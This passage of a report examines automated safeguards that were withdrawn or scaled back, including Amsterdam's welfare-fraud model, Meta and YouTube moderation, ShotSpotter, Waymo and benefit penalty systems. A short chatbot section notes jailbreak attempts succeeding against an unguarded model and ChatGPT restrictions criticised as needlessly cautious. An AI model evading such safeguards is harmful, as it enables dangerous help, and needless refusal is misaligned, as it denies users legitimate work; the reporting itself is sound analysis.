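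They also calculated the same measure for the caseworkers' selections, a comparison missing from most of the other withdrawals. The caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones and women more often than men.

| Who selected | Wrongly flagged more often, by nationality | Wrongly flagged more often, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| First model, test without consequences | Non-Dutch | Men |
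| Reweighted model, same test | Almost no difference | Men |
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women |

Lighthouse Reports judged that the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were, but that the reweighted model was substantially fairer than the caseworkers. The city's internal tests also showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers.

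The caseworkers' result is less certain than it appears in the table, because a flag counted as wrong only if a later reviewer found no good reason for it. If investigators were quicker to find fault with migrants, the flags on migrants would look justified and the bias would be hidden. The caseworkers' apparent bias against Dutch applicants might then come partly from the people checking their work. The city admitted that the labels depended on subjective interpretation. The model has the same weakness because it learned from those labels. The test also left out people whom nobody suspected, because they were never fully investigated.

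Still, the test undermines the assumption that caseworkers are the neutral alternative. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, was not surprised and said the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory.

### The pilot of 2023

The city piloted the reweighted model on live applications in 2023. City documents date the pilot from April, while Lighthouse Reports analysed data from June to August. Nearly 1,600 applications went through the model. If it flagged one, an enforcement officer first decided whether an investigation was justified, a colleague carried out any investigation, and a third member of staff made the final decision on the benefit. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry for Smart Check in the national Algorithm Register, states that decisions were therefore not automated.

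The model was meant to reduce investigations but increased them, and a flagged application was hardly more likely to have a real problem than one chosen by caseworkers before the pilot. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that parents were more likely to be wrongly flagged, a difference the city had not checked for. Reweighting by nationality had widened the gap for full-time parents.

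The model probably produced the extra flags because over half of its training examples had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the ordinary welfare population. In the training data, a score of 0.56 stood for a 56% chance that an application needed investigating. If the true share among ordinary applications was 7%, and they differed from the training data only in that share, the same score would mean a chance of about 9%. A higher threshold would have solved much of this problem, and Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have made that change. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

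Some of the reversal could be chance. If 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 women wrongly flagged. A gap at least that large would still appear about one time in six if the model treated both sexes alike. The same percentage gap would be stronger evidence with more wrong flags, but a three-month pilot was a small test for differences of this size.

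The city's own account is more favourable than the journalists'. According to its research site, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts conflict on performance unless they compare different things. The journalists' account is better supported because they published their figures and method. But neither is based on a direct comparison, because the model had replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot.

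### Why the city stopped

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. He conceded that the city could not definitively rule out that the model discriminated. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city on the project, recommended in early November 2023 that the city stop the pilot. He argued that correcting for migration background would not protect subgroups such as migrant women, and that bias against them would be hard to detect.

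In late November Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the Smart Check project, telling the council that the city could not rule out unintended discrimination. A few months later he said he would have found a pilot with an "enormous bias" very difficult to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The council agreed in April 2024. Smart Check had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at choosing applications to investigate.

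### What the caseworkers went back to

Amsterdam went back to selecting applications through the process it had found biased. Bodaar said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to assess welfare applicants again. By then the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process.

Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 letter to the council drafted by Groot Wassink's office, describes the safeguards. A second person checks every decision on an application, staff can take training on dealing with differences between people, and forms do not ask about religion or origin. The letter concedes that the city cannot prevent bias, because everybody has it. A second reader may catch a wrong refusal but cannot see a pattern across hundreds of files. Smart Check's developers found such patterns, even though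 the model did not use gender or nationality.

Complaints would not reveal the pattern either, because a woman whose application goes to an investigator cannot know that a man with the same file would not have been investigated. The city received 61 complaints in 2021, 124 in 2022 and 116 in 2023 about how its welfare and work department treated people. Since 2020 it had recorded only four whose description mentioned discrimination.

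The most promising item in the letter was a plan to check some applications at random, in addition to those staff select on suspicion. If errors were equally common among the women and men checked at random, but staff still selected more women, the difference would suggest bias. The test would need many checks, because at an error rate of 3%, 1,000 checks would find only about 30 faulty applications. If the city ran the pilot, the results do not seem to be public.

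Caseworkers also have less freedom than the term "human judgment" suggests. The Dutch Labour Inspectorate found that municipalities do not always use their discretion over welfare applications, according to a July 2026 government letter published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). Amsterdam officials complain that national law, which both caseworkers and models must apply, obliges cities to punish people and builds in distrust.

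### Whether stopping was right

The first argument for stopping is that, in the pilot, the model led to more investigations without finding a larger share of real errors. This put an extra burden on applicants for no clear gain. A city has good reason not to adopt a new system if it cannot show that the system is better than the old one.

Some critics would have opposed Smart Check even if it had worked. De Zwart doubts that a government may use data about past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. Amnesty International (2023) warned that Dutch policy could not prevent another benefits scandal, because the government still left room for using origin as a risk factor, and its human rights assessment and algorithm register were not binding. By June 2026, Amnesty wanted governments to ban risk profiling algorithms altogether and to stop using them in the meantime (Van Trigt, *Amnesty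 International*, 2026).

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objects that stopping was also a choice, "a decision to go back to the analog process", with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias the city had made no systematic attempt to correct. The evidence supports them on this point. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often, and the caseworkers had the same bias, so they would also have failed if the city had required them to prove that they did not discriminate.

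That argument justifies continuing to measure both the model and the caseworkers, but not keeping the model as it was. The city could have raised the threshold and run the model beside the caseworkers for another year without acting on its scores, as it had before the pilot. It could also have tested whether caseworkers chose better when they saw the score as advice, which seems to have helped child protection workers in Colorado. Opponents of profiling would still have objected to the use of applicants' data, and the Participation Council would still have complained that this was disproportionate when so few applications are fraudulent.

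By the time the pilot ended, El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023) had proposed a compromise in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*. They advise cities that re-examine existing welfare recipients to combine criteria chosen by experts with random samples. People could dispute the criteria, which they cannot do with a caseworker's hunch, and the random sample would show whether the criteria worked. Cities would still investigate some people purely by chance, which is easier to defend as fair than to explain to someone asked for their bank statements.

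## Automated safeguards cut back after complaints, 2020 to 2026

When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, caseworkers kept choosing which applications to investigate. But when an institution cuts back an automated safeguard, people often can't take over the work, because nobody can read every post on a social network or listen for gunshots on every street. The safeguard then produces fewer false positives, and some harm it would have prevented happens.

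Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, cut back its filters in January 2025. According to figures it has published since, mistaken removals fell sharply in the United States, and violent content took up a larger share of what people saw on Facebook. Meta has changed how it measures that share, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

### YouTube without its reviewers

YouTube had to operate without many of its human reviewers in the spring of 2020. Its software normally flags videos that may break the rules, and the reviewers decide whether they do. The reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020).

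After the pandemic sent reviewers home, YouTube let its software remove many videos without human review, knowing that some were harmless. It deliberately accepted lower accuracy in policing violent extremism and child safety. Limiting the software to what the remaining staff could check would have kept its decisions accurate, but more harmful videos would have stayed up.

The table combines YouTube's own account with company figures reported in Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

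| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | Less than half as many | 11.4 million |
| Removed for violent extremism | About 260,000 | 921,000 |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos restored after an appeal | About 40,000 | 161,000 |

Appeals rose about as fast as removals, but users were twice as likely as before to win them. That suggests the reviewers had been stopping a lot of mistakes. The total number of wrongful removals is hard to estimate. The 161,000 restored videos were only 1.4% of all removals, but users appealed fewer than 3% of removals, so other mistakes may have gone unchallenged. The success rate on appeal probably overstates the error rate for all removals, because people who think they broke the rules rarely appeal.

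Losing the reviewers did not cause all of the extra mistakes, because YouTube had also started removing videos more broadly in the sensitive areas. These figures don't show how many harmful videos stayed up, so they can't establish whether the broader removals protected viewers.

YouTube also reduced the harm from its mistakes. It assigned extra staff to appeals and usually did not issue a strike, a penalty against the uploader's account, for a video that no person had reviewed. By August 2020 it was assigning returning reviewers to the areas where it thought they mattered most. YouTube's account of this period ends with the June figures, too early to show whether accuracy had recovered.

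### What Meta switched off

Meta faced the opposite complaint, that its software removed too much. In December 2024 it removed millions of posts a day and estimated that one or two in every ten removals were mistakes, excluding action against large spam attacks. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that scanning for every kind of violation had led to "too many mistakes and too much content being censored", as quoted in EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025).

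From January 2025, Meta relied more on user reports before acting on less serious violations, but its software kept searching for illegal content and the most serious violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes the other changes. Staff audited the automated systems and turned off those that made too many mistakes until they could improve them. They raised the confidence that other systems needed before removing a post, and sometimes required several layers of review. For teenagers, Meta continued to hide bullying and some other harmful content without waiting for a report.

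Meta tracks harm by prevalence, its estimate of the share of all views that go to content that breaks its rules. A prevalence of 0.07% means seven views in every 10,000. Violent and graphic content on Facebook has changed the most:

| Period | Mistaken removals | Violent content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change in violent content |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 10–20% of removals | 0.06–0.07% of views | |
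| January to March 2025 | US mistakes down by half | About 0.09% | More sharing of such posts, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| April to June 2025 | US mistakes down by more than 75% | Higher again | The changes made to reduce mistakes |
| July to September 2025 | Under 10% of Facebook removals worldwide | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
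| October to December 2025 | Similar, except for a brief fault that more than doubled them | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| April to June 2026 | About 9% of Facebook removals worldwide | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

The later rows come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

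### Did Meta's filters get better, or just do less?

A company can make fewer wrongful removals simply by removing fewer posts. Suppose its software removes 100 posts, 15 of them harmless. If it then removes only 40, four of them harmless, wrongful removals fall by 73%, but the share of removals that are wrong falls only from 15% to 10%.

Meta's mistakes seem to have fallen partly because it removed fewer posts. In the first quarter of 2025 it removed 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, and removals for bullying fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million, according to EMARKETER. Its worldwide error rates in the third quarter of 2025, about 10% on Facebook and up to 13% on Instagram, were still within or close to the range it had estimated for December 2024. By mid-2026 they were about 9% on Facebook and 8% on Instagram. Meta's accuracy therefore probably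 improved, but by less than the 75% fall in US mistakes suggests.

The rise in violent content is also hard to interpret. Its prevalence on Facebook roughly tripled between the end of 2024 and mid-2026, and Meta blamed part of the rise on its effort to reduce mistakes. But the biggest increase came when the people labelling samples had new training and procedures. If they had previously overlooked violent posts, the earlier figures were too low and some of the increase is not real. Prevalence fell at the end of 2025 after Meta adjusted its detection software, which is better evidence that the filters make a difference.

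Meta attributes the 2026 increase to events. Violent content on Instagram rose by the same amount in the same months, from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15%, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it. Meta had also announced that it would start using AI tools to measure prevalence in its 2026 reports, which makes comparison with earlier years even harder.

Prevalence was steady for most other types of content. This is less reassuring for hateful posts, because Meta loosened its hate speech rules at the same time, as Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* points out. Prevalence counts only posts that break the current rules, so a slur that was banned in 2024 but allowed in 2025 would drop out of the count even if more people saw it.

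### An outside count of threats

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse, published its own measurement in June 2026. It collected nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US House, half from each party, from the six months before the change and the six months after. Language models sorted the comments, and a manual check found them about 79% accurate. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026) reports CCDH's finding that violent threats quadrupled and abuse of all kinds tripled.

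The total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026). Dividing by those totals gives a different picture:

| Type of comment | Before | After | Before, per 10,000 comments | After, per 10,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
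| Hateful comments | 6,900 | Over 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |
| All abuse | 24,000 | 78,000 | 109 | 139 |

A politician who gets four times as many threats is worse off, even if the total number of comments has also grown. But the rate per comment is a fairer test of the filters. The rate of threats rose by about two-thirds, while the rate of bullying did not change. Meta had also begun recommending more political posts, which brought in more comments and perhaps angrier ones. The second six months coincided with the start of a new presidency, so some of the increase might have happened under the old filters. Comparing these comments with those on a platform that had not changed its moderation would have helped to separate the causes.

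Meta questioned CCDH's conclusions and said its own data showed that the prevalence of hate speech was stable throughout 2025. Both results could be correct, because comments to 100 politicians are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook.

CCDH also found in Meta's figures that automatic removals fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after, while user reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million. Meta estimated that 10–20% of its removals in general were mistakes. At that rate, at most 7 million of the 35 million were mistakes, but automatic removals fell by almost 18 million. So unless people began posting less abuse, the software stopped removing at least 10 million posts that it would have rightly removed under the old rules. Some of these would be allowed under the new rules, and Meta may have removed others after a report.

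GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy organisation, and two other campaign groups have asked Meta to commission an independent review of the changes. Meta is now building new automated systems. It credits large language models, the technology behind chatbots, with cutting the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026, and plans to use less human review in areas where these models do well. The 2025 cutback therefore seems to have been partly temporary, with a different kind of software replacing the old one.

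### Chicago's gunshot detectors

ShotSpotter, sold by SoundThinking, uses microphones around a city to detect bangs. It locates each bang by comparing when the sound reached each microphone, and alerts the police if the sound seems to be gunfire. Critics in Chicago objected that the alerts sent officers expecting a gunman into mostly Black and Latino neighbourhoods for nothing. In 2021 the city's inspector general reported that police had found evidence of a gun crime in only about 9% of their responses to alerts. The other 91% were not all false alarms, since a shooter can leave before the police arrive.

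Reporters from the South Side Weekly and Type Investigations (2024) compared alerts with police records of gun crimes from January 2023 to August 2024 and found that the sensors had also missed shootings.

Mayor Brandon Johnson ended Chicago's ShotSpotter contract, and the sensors were shut off across the city in September 2024. Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago* notes that he had evidence about the system. A study led by Eric Piza of Northeastern University and funded by the US Justice Department had examined its use in Chicago and Kansas City. According to WBEZ (2024), alerts got police and emergency services to shootings faster and led officers to seize more guns, but they did not reduce fatal shootings or other gun crimes, or help police solve more cases.

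The University of Chicago Crime Lab argued that the debate had focused too much on solving crime. In *Researchers* (2024), an article published just before the contract expired, the lab presented new data on how often shootings are fatal and argued that ShotSpotter helps victims get first aid quickly. It also published its code so that others could check the analysis.

The Northeastern team's result on fatal shootings need not contradict this. Suppose that 1,000 people are shot in a year and 18% of them die, and that faster first aid would lower this to 16%, saving 20 lives. If the number of people shot also rose by 10% for an unrelated reason, deaths would fall only from 180 to 176, hiding most of the benefit. The share of victims who die is a more sensitive measure of first aid than the number of fatal shootings, though it can mislead if the sensors change which shootings the police know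 about.

After the shutdown, police responded to the most urgent emergency calls an average of 4.2 minutes faster in beats that used to have sensors, according to the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*, a separate project that used public records. Responses to calls that did not involve gunshots also got faster. One plausible explanation is that officers no longer had to chase alerts and were free to answer other calls.

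SoundThinking, which sells the sensors, objects in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that a simple before-and-after comparison cannot establish cause. It also argues that the study ignores the sensors' main purpose, which is to detect gunfire when nobody calls the emergency number. The second objection is strong despite the company's obvious financial interest. If a man is shot in an alley and nobody calls, there is no call to time, so his case cannot slow the average. The records leave out the errors that matter most, as they do with benefit claims that nobody checks.

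The shutdown could have both sped up responses to other emergencies and delayed help for some gunshot victims. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of victims' survival before and after the shutdown, which would be the best way to weigh these effects. In June 2026 Brian Hopkins, chair of the city council's public safety committee, planned a meeting to challenge the response-time study, but too few members stayed to hold it, according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026). By then the city had gone almost two years without replacing the system, so it relied on people to call when they heard shots.

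### Waymo and the California freeways

Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless cars, defends them partly as a way to prevent crashes, though they are not a safeguard in the way that a filter is. On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". In one incident, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In another, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The department had already seen corrective measures fail to keep the cars out of construction zones.

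Waymo pointed out that the Highway 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions, but it stopped freeway rides in every city where it offered them. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that this was the company's second halt of the year. The California restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026).

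Fortune reported the same month that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The analysis is strong evidence about the service as a whole, although it comes from the company. It is much weaker evidence about freeways, because most of the miles were on other roads. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, and by the time of the ban it offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

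An average can hide large differences between kinds of road, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 250 million of the miles were on city streets, where human drivers would have had 250 injury crashes, and 20 million were on freeways, where they would have had ten. An 82% reduction would leave Waymo with about 47 crashes instead of 260. If 27 of those were on city streets and 20 on freeways, Waymo would have had twice as many freeway crashes as human drivers. The overall reduction could also be 82% if Waymo were much safer than people on both kinds of road.

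A count of injury crashes also leaves out cases where a car enters a closed lane and happens to miss the workers. If such incidents are common, an injury is likely eventually, and a regulator need not wait for one. But under the ban, some passengers will take the freeway with a human driver, and others will ride in a Waymo on slower streets or stay home. Whether the restriction prevents injuries depends on how safe Waymo is on freeways compared with those alternatives, which the 82% figure does not measure. The department could ask for separate freeway data covering miles, crashes and near misses.

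### Chatbot safeguards

Chatbot developers have made similar adjustments, and usually publish figures for only one kind of error. In May 2025, Anthropic added classifiers to its chatbot model Claude Opus 4. These separate models monitor conversations and block help with making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In the company's earlier automated test, attempts to trick a model into answering dangerous questions succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% with them.

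The classifiers also blocked some harmless conversations. When Anthropic announced Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that it had cut these false positives tenfold since first describing the classifiers, and by half since May. Users could continue an interrupted conversation with an older, lower-risk model. The announcement gave no matching figure for dangerous requests that got through, so it did not show whether Anthropic had made the classifiers more accurate or only more lenient.

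In 2025 OpenAI made ChatGPT more cautious after reports that it had responded badly to people in a mental health crisis, and after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company in August. In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and less enjoyable for many users who had no mental health problems. He said OpenAI now had better ways of handling serious cases, so it would relax the restrictions in most cases.

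Later that month OpenAI published a test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Its updated model responded as the company intended in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version, according to an automated grader. The result supports Altman's claim that the company had become better at protecting people in danger. But the test measured the model before the relaxation he had announced, and it did not measure how often ChatGPT was needlessly cautious, which was the other users' complaint.

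## Which withdrawals, bans and safety rules lasted, 2020 to 2026

About two months after the lawsuit that helped prompt ChatGPT's restrictions, OpenAI announced that it would relax them. Public institutions usually move more slowly because a minister, council or court has to act. Even so, some of their withdrawals and bans ended within one to three years, while others have lasted more than a decade.

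### Australian penalties that came back

Around a million Australians on benefits must attend appointments, do training or meet other conditions in return for their payments, according to a campaign group quoted in The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026). Since 2018, a largely automated system called the Targeted Compliance Framework has penalised people who do not. Someone who misses a condition without a valid reason can get a demerit. After the third demerit, the company that runs the person's job-search programme checks whether they are able to meet the conditions, and after the fifth, Services Australia checks again. Anyone found capable enters a penalty zone, where the first failure costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. The third cancels the payment, with a four-week wait before reapplying.

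Until April 2022, officials had to impose these penalties if the person had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then gave them discretion, which meant somebody had to consider the person's circumstances first, but the software kept cancelling payments without this step. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that 964 people lost their payments this way before July 2024, when the head of the employment department paused these cancellations. Another 45 people then lost payments automatically under a related rule, which the department did not pause until 24 September.

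For 27 months, the law required officials to use their discretion, but none did because the process included no step for it. Quality checks at both agencies missed the error, and the Ombudsman found a significant delay between its discovery and the pause. In the income apportionment cases, by contrast, staff could have rejected the software's calculation but had instructions to follow it.

On 26 October 2026 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations resumed two of the paused measures. It can again cancel a suspended payment if the person does not get back in touch within four weeks, and suspend payments to people who refuse a suitable job. The cancellations had stopped for 25 months. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, reports more than 80,000 cancellations in the year before the pause. At that rate,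 the pause prevented more than 160,000 cancellations, though some of these people may have stopped replying because they had found work.

Nobody took over the cancellations during the pause, so it was a rare chance to learn whether they had any effect. If the threat of cancellation pushes people into work, fewer of them should have found jobs after September 2024 than before. No such comparison seems to be public, and the effect of cancellations would have been hard to isolate because automated suspensions continued throughout.

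The department also restarted the cancellations before it had finished the safeguards. The 2022 Act required it to adopt a Digital Protections Framework, a set of rules for using technology in these decisions. More than four years later, the framework was still a draft, and the department was considering comments from a September 2026 consultation. The Australian Council of Social Service, a welfare charity, objected to restarting without the framework.

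The rule behind the 964 unlawful cancellations is still on hold. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan, who now heads the department, expects the rule to return in early 2027 with human involvement in key parts of the process. Duggan promised that officials would use discretion "where required by law", which leaves open how much judgment they will use where the law does not require it. The Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, recommends that the department more closely monitor the private companies that make some of the decisions.

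### A new model for British benefit claims

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used to suspend payments on every claim for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, that its fraud software flagged. In January 2024 an official told MPs that the department had stopped doing this after complaints from claimants and politicians, according to Big Issue's *DWP should never use AI to suspend benefit claims, experts insist*. The department kept using the software to flag claims.

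By 2025 the DWP had one machine learning model in large-scale use, which flags risky requests for advance payments. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*, the model is about three times better at this than a control group. The savings are small, though. In a letter to MPs, the DWP reported that over three years staff rejected about 7,000 requests the model had flagged, which saved less than £5 million, or at most about £700 per request.

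In November 2026 the department was testing another model to choose existing claims for staff to check, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department promised that staff would make all the decisions. Researchers warned that the model might disadvantage some claimants.

A few weeks earlier, an MP had asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and how the results differed between groups such as men and women. The minister replied that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). That can be true while the test goes ahead, because checking a claim's accuracy is not a fraud investigation, although it could lead to one. The minister gave no figures for different groups. The department could produce them for the new model by also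 checking a random sample of claims, which would give it the baseline that most of the withdrawn systems lacked.

### Facial recognition bans

American cities began banning police use of facial recognition in 2019. According to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*, about 18 had done so by the end of 2020 and five more followed in 2021, but none did in 2022 or the first half of 2023.

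New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020, after a year of protests over George Floyd's death in police custody. Reported homicides then rose to a two-year total 67% higher than that of the previous two years, and the police superintendent argued that officers needed the technology, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022). The council reversed the ban on 21 July 2022, after 19 months, according to *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022) by the Security Industry Association, a trade body whose members benefit from such decisions. The new rule let officers use the software to investigate violent crimes if a superior agreed, as Metz explains in *First, they banned facial recognition. Now they're not so sure*.

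Politico reported in October 2023 that nine of the department's first 15 searches had found no match, and that three of the six matches were wrong. Fifteen searches are too few to measure accuracy, but they can't have done much to reduce the homicide rate.

New Orleans police also did more than the looser rule allowed. In 2025 The Washington Post revealed that they had been receiving live alerts from a private network of cameras that scanned the faces of passers-by. Stanley (2026) writes for the American Civil Liberties Union, in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, that the programme was still running in April 2026, despite a claim that it had been paused.

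Virginia dropped its ban on police use of facial recognition in July 2022, a year after approving it, and now allows the police to use the technology under conditions. The state still does not allow indiscriminate live scanning, according to *Project Dystopia*, by the privacy group EPIC. California's temporary ban on facial recognition in police body cameras was due to expire at the end of 2022 after the state senate failed to make it permanent, CPO Magazine reported.

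San Francisco was the first large American city to ban facial recognition, in 2019. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that the city's police had since asked other agencies to run at least five searches for them, none of which produced a match. Police can also receive tips from shops that use the software, according to The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021). A ban on one agency's use can therefore remain in force while the technology still contributes to its investigations.

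Restrictions have not loosened everywhere. San Diego's mayor switched off the city's streetlight cameras in 2020 until the council could write rules for them. In 2023 the council approved a new network that could also read number plates. In November 2026 it voted to remove that network, after several members changed their minds and concern grew about privacy and police abuse, according to *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights* (Hindmon and Rusch, 2026).

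### Withdrawals that held

The table sets these reversals beside withdrawals that still seem to stand. Durations run to the reversal or to December 2026.

| Withdrawal or ban | Started | Lasted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's facial recognition ban | 2021 | About 1 year | Use under conditions |
| New Orleans' facial recognition ban | December 2020 | 19 months | Use with permission, then live alerts |
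| Australia's pause on job-seeker cancellations | September 2024 | 25 months | Reinstatement in stages |
| San Diego's streetlight cameras | 2020 | About 3 years | A new network, then a vote to remove it |
| Michigan's automatic fraud findings | August 2015 | Over 11 years so far | Staff, with leads from computers |
| Illinois' child risk software | December 2017 | 9 years so far | Workers without a score |
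| Robodebt's income averaging | November 2019 | 7 years so far | Staff with payslips |
| Chicago's heat list | November 2019 | 7 years so far | No list of people |
| England's exam algorithm | August 2020 | 6 years so far | Teachers' grades, then exams |
| Oregon's child risk score | May 2022 | 4½ years so far | A checklist |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | November 2023 | 3 years so far | Caseworkers |

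The list over-represents lasting withdrawals because it starts from famous scandals, and a well-known system is hard to bring back unnoticed. It might never include a police force that quietly buys a similar product under another name. For Illinois and Chicago, the only evidence that the withdrawals lasted is that nobody seems to have reported the systems coming back.

Agencies rarely brought back the same software, but they did automate some of the same tasks again. The Dutch benefits agency began using a different algorithm two years after it dropped its risk model. Computers in Michigan again search for suspicious claims and supply leads to fraud investigators, though that was never the most harmful part of the old system. Michigan's withdrawal is still a real change, because a person must now decide whether somebody committed fraud.

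Whether a measure lasted is better explained by whether anyone with influence wanted the old system back than by its legal force. Michigan's rule is a law, but so were the bans in Virginia and New Orleans, which did not last. Police chiefs wanted facial recognition, and the Australian department was responsible for a penalty system that was still law. Hardly anyone in England wanted to estimate grades by formula once students could sit exams again. Johnson and colleagues found that factors such as press coverage speed up a withdrawal, but these are of little use in predicting whether it lasts, because the pressure fades.

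### Rules that require a person

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed general rules on human oversight. They apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in benefits, policing, schools and hiring. Makers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, notice the temptation to trust them too much, override a result and stop the system. For some facial recognition, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

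None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices a year later. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were not ready. That is a practical reason, but the delay also gives opponents another 16 months to seek further changes to the main group of duties.

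Colorado passed a law in May 2024 that would let people appeal harmful automated decisions about matters such as jobs and housing, with human review where technically feasible. In August 2025, the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026.

Britain's data protection law used to prohibit organisations, with some exceptions, from making significant decisions about people by machine alone. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened that rule. It allows most such decisions if organisations tell people about them and let them object and ask for a person to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. The change moves the burden to the person affected, who must notice the decision and ask for help, an arrangement that did not protect many of the people Robodebt harmed.

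### Whether reviewers catch errors

Human oversight protects people only if the reviewer notices when the system is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. Requiring oversight can then make matters worse, because it reassures the public about a faulty system and shifts the blame for its mistakes to front-line staff. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm suits the task and that the planned oversight works, and then to get approval from a democratic body.

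Experiments mostly support Green's doubts. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend or fail to appear in court. People who saw a risk score predicted less accurately than the score alone, and could not judge how accurate the score was. They also used the score unevenly, which raised their risk predictions for Black defendants and lowered them for white defendants.

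Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists breast scans, each with a category they believed an AI had suggested. When the suggestion was right, about 80% of ratings were correct, whatever the radiologist's experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists rated 20% of scans correctly and the most experienced 45%.

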